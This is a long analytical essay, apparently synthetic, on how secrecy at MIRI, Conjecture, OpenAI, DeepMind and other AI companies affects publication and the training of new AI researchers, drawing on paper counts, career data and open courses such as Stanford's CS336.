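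Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that began with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and himself. Soares mentored them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa recalls that the main aim was to learn how Soares thought, but that Soares withheld most of his specific ideas because they were too close to capabilities research. As Kwa understood it, Soares thought that good researchers could manage without these ideas and that the team's chance of success was too small to justify the risk of sharing them, though withholding them presumably made that chance even smaller.

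The team could share its own ideas with outsiders but needed approval to share Soares's. After months of absorbing his way of thinking, its members found it hard to tell the two apart. Working out where each idea came from would have taken a long discussion, so they mostly kept quiet. When they eventually spoke to Shlegeris, who had left MIRI by then, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have quit the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares had hoped that secrecy would let researchers think without worrying about what was safe to publish, but in every conversation with an outsider, Kwa's team had to worry about what it was allowed to say.

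In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa later made a rough estimate of the danger. He multiplied the chance that Soares's way of thinking would help capabilities research by the chance that it would spread to the people doing that research.

| | 15% chance that it helps | 45% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Team shares carefully (15% chance that it spreads) | 2% | 7% |
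| Team talks to many people but doesn't publish (50%) | 7.5% | 22.5% |

The right-hand column shows the estimates Kwa would have given earlier, when he had more confidence in some of the methods. By those estimates, talking freely would have added about 16 percentage points to the danger, compared with about five by his later estimate. A team that thinks highly of its ideas therefore has more reason to hide them, but hiding them also prevents outsiders from challenging that opinion. Kwa suggested that such a team should work in public until it starts getting impressive results and then go private, since a breakthrough was unlikely to come suddenly.

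His teammates were less critical. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in 2023, thought the restrictions were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Barnett's view was between Gillen's and Kwa's. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with Soares. Soares added that he had perhaps not made clear to the others that the team's duty of secrecy was to Hebbar and his judgement. The team may therefore have been more cautious than Soares required.

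### Conjecture's written rules

Clear written rules might have prevented that misunderstanding. Conjecture, an alignment start-up founded in London in 2021, published its rules in full. It classed every project as secret, private or public. Each secret project had a list of the people who knew about it and a list of what they could tell others. The company's head, Connor Leahy, knew all the secrets and settled doubtful cases. Employees and interns signed nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job. Where it could, Conjecture made whole projects secret rather than single ideas, because single ideas are very hard to keep track of, as Kwa's team found. Staff could tell each other that they had a secret project, which would have made MIRI's rule against asking unnecessary.

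Conjecture kept the lists short because secrets are more likely to leak when more people know them, which is also why a large closed school is risky. It estimated that if 30 people each had a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance of no leak would be 21%. But the company also believed that nearly all ideas are "brain food", valuable only because other people can use them to think, so short lists made most ideas less valuable.

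Besides keeping Conjecture's inventions secret, staff weren't supposed to reveal the company's interest in any published technique for training neural networks faster. A student could read the paper describing such a technique, but wouldn't learn from Conjecture that it was the one worth reading out of thousands.

The policy also affected whom the company wanted to hire. Conjecture expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on its staff, because most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and talked about work when they did. It preferred not to employ people who found secrets hard to keep, but admitted that it couldn't be so selective in practice and that most people can't predict how they will cope. The company could therefore reject an applicant for a reason unrelated to research ability, based on little more than an interviewer's impression.

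### A public subject and an open application

MIRI's secrecy became less important as it moved away from technical research. In 2018, Soares wrote that the institute's strength was research, not outreach. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute said it most hoped for a worldwide agreement to prevent the creation of powerful AGI, a goal that requires arguing in public. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

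A public subject is also easier to teach. In *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for an eight-week programme in 2026 that paid $1,200 a week. Barnett had been on Kwa's team. Fellows could work from home after a first week in Berkeley, and could choose a project from a list or design their own. The suggested topics included how to detect AI training on monitored chips and what negotiators could learn from the history of arms control. The application took about an hour. One of the programme's main goals was to find people to hire.

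The fellowship still wasn't open to beginners, as Brewer and Barnett wanted applicants with experience in research or policy. Soares hadn't required research experience when he was hiring engineers for secret work, so how much a newcomer needs to know evidently depends on the job as well as on secrecy. Brewer and Barnett also couldn't sponsor visas, so the fellowship would not have got Viktoriya out of Russia.

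## What AI companies publish, and how that has changed

MIRI stopped publishing a line of research that few outsiders were following, but the companies that train the largest AI models now withhold work that far more people want to learn from. They made this change in small steps, usually without announcing a rule as plainly as MIRI did. Founding documents, emails and press reports show how their policies changed. Counts of papers and models give some idea of how much the changes mattered.

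### OpenAI's promise and its exceptions

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, it said in *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk, his future co-chair, that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The announcement didn't mention this exception. OpenAI (2024) published Altman's email in a post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while Musk was suing it.

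The founders also hoped the announcement would attract staff. In an email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. On launch day, he advised the founding team to look for brilliant people who hadn't finished a degree and to hire them before they made a breakthrough.

In January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the released emails wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous, and linked to an essay making the case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's argument for his colleagues. If an AI could suddenly improve itself to overwhelming ability, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should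 become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup." Sutskever had explained that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", even though sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI later used this exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The main text of *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, but VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted the full sentence from the same release.

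The missing words matter because they make openness temporary. The safety reason for secrecy gets stronger as AGI approaches, while the recruitment reason for openness lasts only while a laboratory needs publications to hire. A laboratory that followed Sutskever's reasoning would stop publishing its methods at about the time they became most worth learning.

OpenAI didn't hide that it might later share less of its research. In March 2016, a fact checker for Wired asked whether the company was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. A mission statement written when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers still listed publishing at the top machine learning conferences as one of its activities.

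By 2017, publication alone was becoming less useful to outsiders. In June, Sutskever told Musk that university laboratories used to be able to compete with Google because Google's chips let it run more experiments, but not bigger ones. Laboratories could now combine hundreds of chips to run a single experiment 100 times as large. Sutskever thought the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

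OpenAI first became well known for withholding its work with GPT-2. It published the paper at the start but released the model in stages, putting out the full version nine months later and saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone who paid could use the model immediately, but the technical report left out its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety, whereas Sutskever's email had considered only the danger of publishing and the benefit to recruitment.

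### Google DeepMind's embargo

For about a decade, large technology companies hired academics by promising they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that this changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with the top AI companies asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had toughened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, which produces text or images (Nolan,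 *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company acknowledged a change in policy, and traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. The two sides therefore agree that DeepMind has become more restrictive, though they disagree about how much it now holds back.

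One reason was that OpenAI had built its GPT models on a design Google published. Google researchers introduced that design, the Transformer, in a 2017 paper, and almost all of today's language models use it. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez reports that a DeepMind researcher said the company wouldn't release that paper now. If Google had kept the design to itself, students might have spent years learning older methods.

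Researchers said DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). These papers had little to do with trade secrets. Newcomers learn a lot from reports of what doesn't work, so if companies publish mainly their successes, students will waste time on ideas that insiders already know are bad.

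An embargo is much milder than permanent secrecy because the paper does eventually come out. But six months is a long time in this field, and an intern whose best paper is under embargo can't show it to the next employer. Young physicists had the same problem in 1941. Embargoes may also affect DeepMind's hiring, which Nolan reports weakened as the rules tightened. But better pay elsewhere is at least as good an explanation, and many of those who left went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also keep a lot of their work private.

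### Where the companies stood in late 2026

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and other faults. They are among the few people who can study a closed model in detail without working for the company that made it, so their reports are valuable to people without that access.

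Some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. A student who can't read how GPT-4 was trained can still use it and see what it does, but if a company never releases a model, outsiders know only what the company or its evaluators choose to report.

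Anthropic and OpenAI still publish research. Anthropic described two new attacks on codes in full in July 2026, but in December it joined OpenAI in withholding the methods behind more serious attacks. Both companies decide what to publish case by case, as does DeepMind through its internal review. This approach is more flexible than MIRI's policy, but newcomers can't easily tell whether a subject is missing from the literature because nobody has worked on it or because the people who did aren't allowed to discuss it.

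### Counts of start-ups' papers

Counting companies' papers is one way to check these accounts. In July 2026, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team posted a study of all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, but only those whose first or corresponding author worked for the company, as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (roughly, "More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), a Chinese newspaper report by 许 (2026), gives the main results.

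The team found 2,077 papers, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half the companies had published none. The most cited 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers. The start-ups' papers made up about 0.1% of all AI papers published in 2025.

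These figures make start-ups look more secretive than they are. Many of OpenAI's employees sell or support its products and would never write a paper. The study wouldn't count a paper led by a university student, even if it had company co-authors. It also excluded Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have published a great deal, because they aren't start-ups. The biggest omission is the blog posts and technical reports that companies put on their own websites. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that start-ups often announce models this way, with code or data attached, because they move too fast for peer review, which can take months or years. Ghosh thought it mattered less where a company published than whether it released enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

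Ioannidis mainly wanted to know whether anyone could check the companies' claims. In 2015, he had been the first to question publicly why Theranos, a blood-testing start-up later exposed as a fraud, had published no peer-reviewed research. Students read publications for a slightly different reason, which is to learn how to build a model. Careful test results can show that a model works without teaching them that, while an informal blog post with working code may teach them a lot.

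Other researchers quoted in the article weren't surprised by the silence. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with patents, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosing technical progress. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the Transformer as a warning. Google patented parts of it, but nobody paid Google to use it. This weakens Bostrom's point that a company can publish and patent the same work, because a patent that nobody pays for is worth less to the company than keeping the work secret.

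### Better papers from fewer companies

Papers at the leading conferences have become much easier to learn from. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They had a language model read each paper's text and record whether it documented each of seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, data and hardware. They refined the model's instructions using 400 papers that people had already classified, then checked another 160 themselves.

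The share of experimental papers with openly available code rose from 13% to 69%. Coakley and colleagues then estimated how many of the papers others could reproduce. In an earlier study, researchers had reproduced 86% of the papers that shared both code and data and 33% of those that shared only data. Coakley and colleagues multiplied the size of each group by its success rate and left out papers with private data.

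| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares code and data | 11% | 64% |
| Shares data only | 57% | 27% |
| Uses private data | 32% | 9% |
| Estimated share others could reproduce | 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57% ≈ 28% | 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64% |

The increase in sharing is more certain than the estimate of reproducibility. The earlier study tried to reproduce only 22 papers, and its 86% is six successes out of seven. A link in a paper doesn't guarantee that the code is complete or works. Coakley and colleagues cite an attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for just under half. Still, a student in 2024 had far more code to practise on than a student in 2014, partly because there were ten times as many papers.

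Researchers seem to have begun sharing more mostly without being told to. Sharing was already rising when four of the five conferences introduced checklists asking authors to document their experiments, and Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that the checklists sped it up overall, though authors did describe their hardware more often afterwards.

The share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. This doesn't prove that companies published fewer papers, since universities may have published many more. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar turning point with a different method. Among nearly 50,000 papers from ten conferences, the share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound on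 company involvement, because researchers who work for a company may not acknowledge it as a funder. Since the data end in 2022, the decline began before ChatGPT intensified the race.

Company-funded papers also had a disproportionate influence. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of those from 2018 to 2022 as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. They suggested that large companies no longer need conferences to get attention and are moving to their own channels. If so, a falling share at conferences is partly due to companies publishing in blogs and technical reports instead, and only partly due to secrecy. Readers who know which company blogs to follow can still find the work published there, but a student who searches the academic literature would miss it, just as they would miss work kept secret.

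### How sharing can improve while methods disappear

When companies publish, they now document their work at least as well as universities. Until 2017, academic papers usually did better on Coakley and colleagues' seven measures, but from 2018 industry papers did better more often. Over the whole period, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Companies became more secretive while sharing code for a larger percentage of the papers they published. Withholding sensitive papers can by itself raise that percentage. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year. Twenty describe the methods behind its best models, and it shares the code for four of them. The other 80 are less sensitive, and it shares the code for 48. The company therefore shares code for 52% of its papers. If it stops publishing the 20 sensitive papers, the figure rises to 60%, even though it shares code for fewer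 papers than before.

The numbers are invented, but Coakley and colleagues similarly suspected that the remaining industry papers might be essentially academic research, and that companies shared the code and data because these no longer gave them a competitive edge.

This effect can't explain the improvement in the whole field, where most researchers now share more than they did. To raise the share of papers with code and data from 11% to 64% only by removing papers that lacked them, about 83 of every 100 papers would have had to disappear. Instead, the conferences published ten times as many papers.

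Publication counts don't measure how much valuable work has gone unpublished. The evidence that such work is missing from the literature comes from the GPT-4 report, the DeepMind scientists, and the low scores many companies get for transparency. All of it concerns the methods that someone who wants to work on the largest models most needs to learn. A student can now get a better education from published AI research than ever before, but will still have a lot to learn after joining a leading company.

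### Open models with less information

Many companies release the weights of their models, but these paper counts don't include those releases. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It counted at most one download of a model per user per day, to limit how much automated software distorted the figures. For the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads, trained annotators looked up details such as whether the developer had disclosed the training data.

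Models whose training data was disclosed and available made up 79% of downloads in 2022. Their share fell to 59% in 2023, 54% in 2024 and 39% in 2025.

The figure doesn't show that half the developers stopped disclosing their data, because it is weighted by downloads and also falls when users switch to models from developers who never disclosed any. In 2022, people mostly downloaded small models that sort or compare texts and images. By 2025, they were downloading many more that write text or make pictures, and the average model was far larger. These newer kinds of models are worth more, so companies have more reason to hide the data used to train them. Whatever the cause, a student who picks a popular model today is much less likely to be able to find out what data it was trained on.

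Coakley and colleagues found that papers increasingly use open datasets. This is compatible with companies disclosing less about their training data, because a paper can test a model on a public dataset even if nobody outside the company knows what the model was trained on. Both trends can continue for as long as academics experiment on models that companies trained.

### What Chinese releases offer learners

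Chinese companies now supply many of the open models that students practise on. Among models less than a year old, they accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had about 14%. (Most of the rest went to individuals and international groups, many of whom repackage other people's models.)

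Downloads don't show what people do with a model, and nobody seems to have counted how many people use one to learn. But some popular models are well suited to it. Although DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded of the new models, is far too large for a student's own computer, the ten most downloaded also included a Qwen model with half a billion weights, compressed to run on modest hardware. A beginner can retrain a model of that size, break it and start again without spending much. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with about 400 million weights or fewer, so most users probably can't run anything very large.

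These releases are most useful for learning how developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step after its main training. A student can try a published method on the released weights. The best teaching material often comes from people who have done this and shared their work, as the DAPO team did.

The releases are much less helpful for learning how to do the main training. The weights result from thousands of decisions about what data to use and in what order, and it is very hard to work out those decisions from the weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose little about their data, so researchers can learn more about this stage from a smaller model whose makers fully documented how they trained it, such as Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

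Chinese releases therefore replace some of what American companies stopped publishing, mainly outlines of methods and strong models to try them on. They don't replace the data, training code or experience of very large runs. The supply also depends on a few companies that could stop publishing. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but by 2025 their share was marginal.

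## Where AI researchers train and work

Career data show how many AI researchers leave universities for industry, at what age, and how much more industry pays. The most detailed figures end in 2021, before most of the leading companies tightened their rules on publication. They are out of date, but they cover a period when secrecy could not have been the main cause of these moves.

### Leaving the university

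*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It matches authors in a large database of academic papers to the Census Bureau's confidential job records by name, employer and location. These records show where people work and what they earn whether or not they publish. Earlier studies often tracked people through their publications, so they could not follow anyone who stopped publishing.

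The share of these researchers working in industry, meaning any employer other than a university or college, rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely as older ones to leave a university in a given year. The pay figures below are in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving universities each year, under 40 | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Share leaving universities each year, 40 and over | 0.6% | 1.1% |
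| Yearly pay of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Yearly pay of the top 1% in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

If 6.6% of a university's younger researchers leave every year, about 29% will have gone after five years (1 − 0.934⁵ ≈ 0.29), compared with 15% at the 2001 rate. Some of the researchers who left were probably doctoral students starting their first jobs, because the data include students on a university's payroll. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

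The gap between top pay in industry and in universities grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. Most researchers who move to industry gain far less. Three years after leaving, they had gained about 63% in pay relative to similar people who had moved between universities. The largest offers have grown since 2021. Meta reportedly offered one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up, $250 million over four years, according to *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026).

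After 2017, when Google published the Transformer, young researchers increasingly went to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Part of this increase may be just because Google itself turned 20 in 2018 and began to count as one of these companies.

### The first job after a doctorate

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reports each year where new AI PhD graduates of American and Canadian universities go. The figures for 2011 and 2022 come from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, and those for 2024 come from its *AI Index Report 2026*.

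| | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 2022 | 70.7% | 20.0% |
| 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of these graduates who went into industry hardly changed, rising from 280 to 288. The number who took university jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea that academia is suffering a brain drain. (The same report also puts industry's share at 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024, but those figures leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in jobs that didn't fit the main categories.)

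These numbers are small, and they come from a survey of university departments. On average, about 73% of American institutions answer it, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Fortune (2025) used a much broader definition, under which American universities awarded 4,854 AI-relevant doctorates in mathematics and computer science in 2022. By that definition, 70% of graduates took private-sector jobs in 2023. A first job at a university may also be a temporary post before a move to a company.

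The shift back towards universities may already be over. The Computing Research Association found that the share of new PhDs across all computing fields who went into industry fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025.

### What universities can still build

许 reports that university laboratories working alone built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s. Their share has since fallen below 10%, and by 2022 companies working alone were building about 81% of the leading models. Stanford HAI's separate list of notable models for 2023 included 51 from industry, 15 from universities and 21 built jointly by the two (Stanford HAI's 2024 report). By 2025, industry was producing more than 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report.

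Universities' share could fall even if they build as many models as before, because companies now build so many more. But the falling share does mean that university students seldom work on the largest models. Universities also have much less to spend than companies. In 2021, the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone (*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

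With modest computing power, academics can still retrain small open models, test large ones and work on theory. Occasionally they build larger models. A Stanford doctoral student developed Marin 32B, an open model with about ten times as many weights as Hugging Face's SmolLM3, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (roughly, "Top American professors leave in droves for AI giants such as OpenAI and Anthropic"). The student's supervisor, Sanmi Koyejo, joined Meta in July 2026.

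Public schemes can give academics access to more computing power. In January 2024, the United States launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers can apply for time on computers that government agencies and companies provide. This access lets a student run a larger experiment, but it doesn't provide a company's unpublished methods or experienced engineers who can help when a run goes wrong.

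### Separating secrecy from pay, computing and data

A researcher who moves from a university to a leading company gets more money, more chips, better data and access to unpublished methods all at once, so the move alone is little evidence of which of these mattered. The four causes would still have somewhat different observable effects.

| Cause | Prediction | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Researchers go wherever pay is highest, including finance | Compare companies that pay about the same but have different publication rules |
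| Computing | People whose work needs large training runs leave first | Compare academics who narrowly won public computing time with those who narrowly missed it |
| Data | People whose work needs private data leave first | Check whether fewer leave after someone releases a large public dataset |
| Secrecy | People who want to learn unpublished methods join, while people who want to publish stay away | Compare a company's applicants before and after it changes its publication rules |

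Researchers released ImageNet, a public dataset of millions of labelled images, in 2009, just as academics' departures for industry began to speed up. In 2012, a neural network classified its images so well that companies began competing for people who knew how to build such networks. In this case, better public data seems to have made academics more valuable to companies without giving them much reason to stay in academia. The network also needed powerful chips, so the effect of the data is hard to separate from the effect of the hardware.

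The timing is evidence against secrecy as the main reason researchers leave universities. Between 2010 and 2021, while large technology companies still promised academics that they could publish, the share of younger researchers leaving universities each year rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. After 2022, when the companies became more secretive, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry fell.

Industry hired nearly the same number of new AI PhDs in 2022 and 2024, so its share may have fallen simply because universities produced more of them. Secrecy could also have put researchers off, but hiring figures might not show this, because a company with a fixed number of jobs will hire the same number of people however many apply. Data on applications would help to settle the question, but companies rarely release them.

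The evidence closest to an experiment concerns individual papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studies about 18,000 people who first submitted work to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. Because ICLR publishes referees' scores and the papers it rejects, the study could compare authors whose papers were accepted with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

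Having a paper accepted by the conference raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, which supports Bostrom's view that papers help young researchers show employers what they can do. Because anyone could read the rejected papers too, the difference probably comes from the conference's approval rather than from the research being public.

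The result suggests that an embargo could hurt a young researcher's prospects, but it can't show whether a company that stops publishing attracts fewer people or different ones. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a company's publication policy. The six companies in the ICLR study don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Two policy changes would be worth studying. Apple moved from secrecy towards openness in December 2016, according to Chief Learning Officer's *How Brain Drain from Academia Could Impact the AI Talent Pool*. An economist could compare the people Apple hired before and after with those hired by similar companies whose rules stayed the same. Google DeepMind's embargo applied to some papers on generative AI, so the company's researchers in other areas could serve as a comparison group. But rivals were probably offering the generative AI researchers more money at the same time,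 so the comparison would also need pay data.

A drop in papers from companies doesn't prove secrecy. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year relative to those who had moved between universities. The researchers who moved to industry also received many more patents, which disclose inventions to the public. Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that moves to the six companies reduced the number of public AI papers by about 1,050 a year. They consider this figure rough because researchers may publish more than usual just before they move, to attract an offer. These declines happened at companies that mostly allowed publication, so part of the explanation may be that companies reward other kinds of work.

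### Losing teachers and independent experts

When professors leave for AI companies, universities lose their teaching too. 张's article, which summarises a report by The Information, names three professors besides Koyejo who joined AI companies in 2026. Bo Li went from the University of Illinois to Meta, Maissam Barkeshli from the University of Maryland to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain from the University of Southern California to Google DeepMind. According to 许, a rough count by The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

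Gofman and Jin, whose work Miserocchi and colleagues cite, found that students founded fewer start-ups after technology companies hired away their AI professors. This is the clearest evidence of harm to students, but it doesn't show how much less they learned.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that ideally academics would spend time in industry, learn things they couldn't at a university, and come back to teach them. Akcigit and colleagues' figures suggest that academics used to return fairly often, since about 30% of those who left for industry were no longer there five years later. But Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay, saying it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. Those who do return can't teach what their former employer keeps secret.

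Companies also hire people the public might want as independent judges. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern AI, partly because lab staff use models months ahead of anything the public has. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs. Some observers worried that company backing would distort the professors' research.

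For the biggest training runs, it is largely true that companies can now train people in ways universities can't. Universities also hired more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, so they aren't running out of junior staff. But company training makes up for the loss of technical skill better than for the loss of outside experts, because even excellently trained employees aren't independent of the company.

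### Who is left out

Between 2011 and 2021, about 55% of AI researchers in American industry were born outside the United States, including 19% in China and 10% in India, according to Akcigit and colleagues. If the government required security clearances for work on frontier models, as Aschenbrenner proposed, companies could lose many of these researchers, although some have since become citizens.

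Many foreign researchers first come to the United States as students, and that route is narrowing. At least 64% of new doctoral students in computer science in 2025 were not US residents. Applications from abroad to 63 departments had nearly doubled since 2022, but the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in 2025 (Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*). The Association of American Universities (AAU) blames uncertain federal funding for a similar fall in doctoral admissions at major research universities. It also reports that the government issued a third fewer visas to international students that year.

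Where someone studies matters too. Ten universities, led by Georgia Tech and MIT, awarded about a fifth of American doctorates in AI software and related subjects in 2024. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that young, highly cited academics from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. A student at a less prominent university may be just as able but have fewer teachers with contacts at AI companies.

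Between the early 2000s and around 2020, women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in universities, but only from 19% to 23% in industry. In the ICLR study, an accepted paper helped male students get jobs at the large companies and female students get permanent-track university posts. The study doesn't show how much of this difference came from the students' preferences and how much from the employers'.

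All these figures leave out people who never enter the field. Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher only after a first paper, and the doctoral surveys cover only people admitted to a North American university. A self-taught programmer in Lagos who gives up because the useful methods are secret wouldn't appear in either source.

### Junior jobs and AI agents

AI agents may also reduce the number of openings for beginners. Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's estimate that agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works. A laboratory could therefore hire fewer junior people to run experiments, or it could hire more, since each could supervise several agents and get more done.

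Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But most software developers don't do research, and the fall may have other causes besides AI. New computing PhDs from American universities were still finding work in 2025. Of the 1,515 whose employment status was known to their departments, only 11 were unemployed, according to the Computing Research Association. The status of another 578 was unknown. AI agents have also improved a great deal since 2025.

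Internships and residencies may be the jobs most at risk, since newcomers there learn by doing small, well-defined tasks that an agent can now often do faster. Neither set of figures includes these positions. A company that gives those tasks to agents may save money but close one of the few ways outsiders can learn its unpublished methods.

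## Training programmes that work beside closed laboratories

Someone who can't get an internship at a leading laboratory can still train for AI research. Universities and independent groups put whole courses online, some organisations pair newcomers with experienced researchers, and a few laboratories train people who have never worked in AI. Several of these programmes started or grew after 2022, while the leading companies were publishing less, so they are a good test of the claim that closed development rules out open training schools.

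### Courses anyone can follow

Stanford publishes the lectures and assignments for CS336, its course on building a language model from scratch, online for anyone to use. In the spring 2026 version, students write the parts of a Transformer themselves, train a small model and make the code run efficiently on several GPUs. They then turn raw web pages into training data and train a model to reason about mathematics problems.

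Anyone can follow the course from home without applying, but it isn't for beginners. Students need Python, university mathematics and some machine learning, and Stanford warns that they will write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. They also have to rent a GPU. In March 2026, Stanford listed providers' standard prices of about $5 to $7.50 an hour for one high-end GPU. One provider's free allowance of $30 a month would pay for nearly five hours.

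One assignment in Stanford's CS336 course teaches students to plan a training run they could never afford. Companies do this by training several small models, plotting how the error falls as computing power rises, and extending the curve. The students instead request the results of training runs from a server and fit the curve to those. According to Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch*, an automatic summary of the first lecture, the server stores the results in advance and students have a limited budget for requesting them. The lecture also covers published rules of thumb, such as training a model with 70 billion weights on about 1.4 trillion words and word fragments.

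A school open to everyone can teach a great deal about how companies build large models, but many people struggle to learn this way. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a five-week course in London whose teaching material other groups can use. It covers the basics of neural networks, how to look inside a model, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and how to test models for dangerous behaviour. Participants work in pairs, with teaching assistants on call, and spend the last week on projects.

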